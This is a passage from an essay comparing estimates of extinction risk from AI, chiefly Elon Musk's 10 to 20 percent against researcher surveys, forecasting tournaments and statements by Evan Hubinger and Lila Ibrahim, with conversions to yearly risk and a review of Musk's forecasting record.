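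Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on which outcome they are asked about. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, with the word "unimpeded" added. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. Musk's 10 to 20 percent is well below the audience's mean, but people who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

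### Converting the totals to a risk per year

To compare estimates with different deadlines, we can convert each into a constant yearly risk. If P is the chance of a catastrophe within T years, the yearly risk p is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The formula works because surviving T years means surviving each of them. With a 10 percent risk over ten years, the chance of survival is 0.9. The yearly chance of survival is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 percent.

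| Estimate | Outcome | Total | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, to Cruz | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 10 to 20 percent | 5 to 10 years | 1.0 to 4.4 percent |
| AI researchers, mean | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 14.4 percent | 100 years | 0.16 percent |
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5 percent | 100 years | 0.05 percent |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3 percent | 78 years | 0.04 percent |
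| Superforecasters, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38 percent | 78 years | 0.005 percent |

Musk's answer to Cruz implies a yearly risk seven to 28 times that implied by the survey's mean, and 20 to 85 times that implied by its median. The real gap is larger, because the survey's outcome also included disempowerment, which people could survive. Most of his remarks give no deadline, so they can't be included in the table.

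The calculation's serious weakness is that it assumes the risk is the same every year, which hardly anyone believes. At a constant yearly risk, Musk's answer to Cruz would imply a 65 to 99 percent chance of annihilation within a century, and he has never suggested anything like that. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a 0.02 percent chance by 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050, which implies a yearly risk about 20 times as high after 2030 as before it.

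Suppose Musk believes that the danger comes when superintelligence arrives, and that a superintelligence that hasn't killed us by 2035 never will. His estimate for the century would then be the same 10 to 20 percent as his estimate for the decade. He would agree with the researchers' average of 14.4 percent about the total risk but disagree greatly about when it comes. That view is coherent, and it might be his. He still wouldn't be in the middle of the field, since the typical researcher said 5 percent.

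The timing makes a large practical difference. If the risk is 14.4 percent spread over a century, there are decades to do safety research, watch how weaker systems fail and write laws. Someone who expects 20 percent within ten years should want governments to act at once, because there is almost no time for that work.

### Hubinger's deadline and Ibrahim's refusal

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was more specific than Musk usually is. He gave both an outcome and a ten-year deadline in his September 2026 estimate, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes from the BBC. His estimate averages over 1 percent a year, close to the bottom of the range Musk gave Cruz. Hubinger works on alignment, so his estimate deserves more attention than Musk's.

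Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 or 60. It's also unclear whether he was assuming inadequate safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarizes him as saying that the risk from current models is low and that the 10 percent applies to future AI "without proper safeguards". The headlines of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) don't include that condition. If Hubinger did intend it, and thought there was an even chance of safeguards that removed the danger completely, a 10 percent risk without them would be 5 percent overall.

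A month earlier, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, had declined to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. She told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that it was "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing". She had nonetheless signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as seriously as nuclear war.

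Ibrahim questioned Musk's claim to The Economist that money won't matter in 2036. She did not dispute his odds of extinction, though the headline of Royle's article, which says she disagrees with his predictions, could suggest that she did. She thinks nobody can know the odds of extinction or whether money will matter in 2036.

Ibrahim's answer is more honest if she has no idea whether the risk is nearer to 0.1 percent or 20 percent. But people have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and someone who refuses to guess leaves the estimate to others. Hubinger's statement is more useful because it is specific enough for a colleague to object that ten years is too soon or that 10 percent is too high.

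### Musk's forecasts with dates

Musk's best-known dated forecasts are about self-driving cars, and they have been very inaccurate. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He also told CNBC's David Faber to expect full self-driving in 2023. None of these happened on time.

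His record on AI is harder to judge. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists his date for human-level AI as 2029, based on posts on X, and calls his predictions consistent. But in March 2024 he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025. Perhaps he had different milestones in mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the expert panel's median date for human-level AI, if it comes this century, was 2050, so the experts evidently thought it hadn't arrived by the spring of 2026. That doesn't make Musk wrong, because a 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. We would need many more such forecasts from him to judge whether his even odds are any good.

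The panel may well be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The tournament's experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress. This gives some support to Musk's date for human-level AI, which is about 20 years earlier than the panel's.

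Predicting technology too early affects the timing of Musk's extinction estimates more than the total probability. If he expects superintelligence by 2030 and it arrives in 2040, his estimate of the chance of annihilation by 2035 was far too high, but his estimate of the chance of annihilation at some point could still be right. His optimism could also make his estimates too low, since a man who underestimates how hard it is to make a car drive safely may underestimate how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe.

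The tournament results suggest that we can learn very little about a person's long-run risk estimates from their forecasting record. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. Other forecasters have been both worried and accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three quarters of whom gave over a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate.

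Musk's failed predictions about self-driving cars are a good reason to distrust his dates, but not to think that the risk of extinction is lower than he says. Even a perfect record wouldn't have been a good reason to believe his estimate of that risk.

### Is a rough, steady range worth having?

Defenders of offhand estimates have a reasonable case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even subjective estimates are important for deciding policy, since nobody has an objective probability. Many decisions also don't require precision. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. A regulator who believed Musk would act much the same at 10 percent as at 20.

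The serious disagreement is between 20 percent and about 0.12 percent, the two positions in the institute's experiment with 22 people, and Musk's range doesn't help in choosing between them. The range also makes him look surer than he should be, because it covers only a factor of two, while informed people who had spent weeks on the question were more than a factor of 160 apart. Since he took the number from Geoffrey Hinton, it barely counts as another opinion.

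The steadiness of Musk's range is also weak evidence that his view has been steady. Moving from 10 to 20 percent raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, so new evidence could multiply his odds of doom by 2.25 and still leave him inside the range, without listeners noticing. He may have changed his mind several times since 2024, or not thought about it since.

The researchers' estimates of extinction risk were also steady, which we know only because Grace and colleagues asked the same questions in both 2022 and 2023. The median answers stayed at 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question, even though the date by which researchers gave machines even odds of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Either the researchers thought faster progress made no difference to the danger, which would be strange, or they too were giving a familiar round number.

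The complaint that nobody can check Musk's number also applies, to some extent, to the structured forecasts. The 14.4 percent estimate covers the next 100 years, so no one can count survival against it until 2123. Musk's answer to Cruz has a deadline, but we won't learn much about its accuracy even if 2035 passes without a catastrophe. An estimate of 20 percent implies an 80 percent chance of survival, and an estimate of 1 percent implies a 99 percent chance. Survival would be only about 1.24 times as likely if the lower estimate was right, so it would be very weak evidence for that estimate.

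The structured forecasts are clearly better than Musk's statements at showing how new evidence would change the estimate. The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if it matches the best humans by then. Anyone can check in 2030 which estimate applies. Musk isn't on record as saying what would lower his estimate to 5 percent or raise it to 40.
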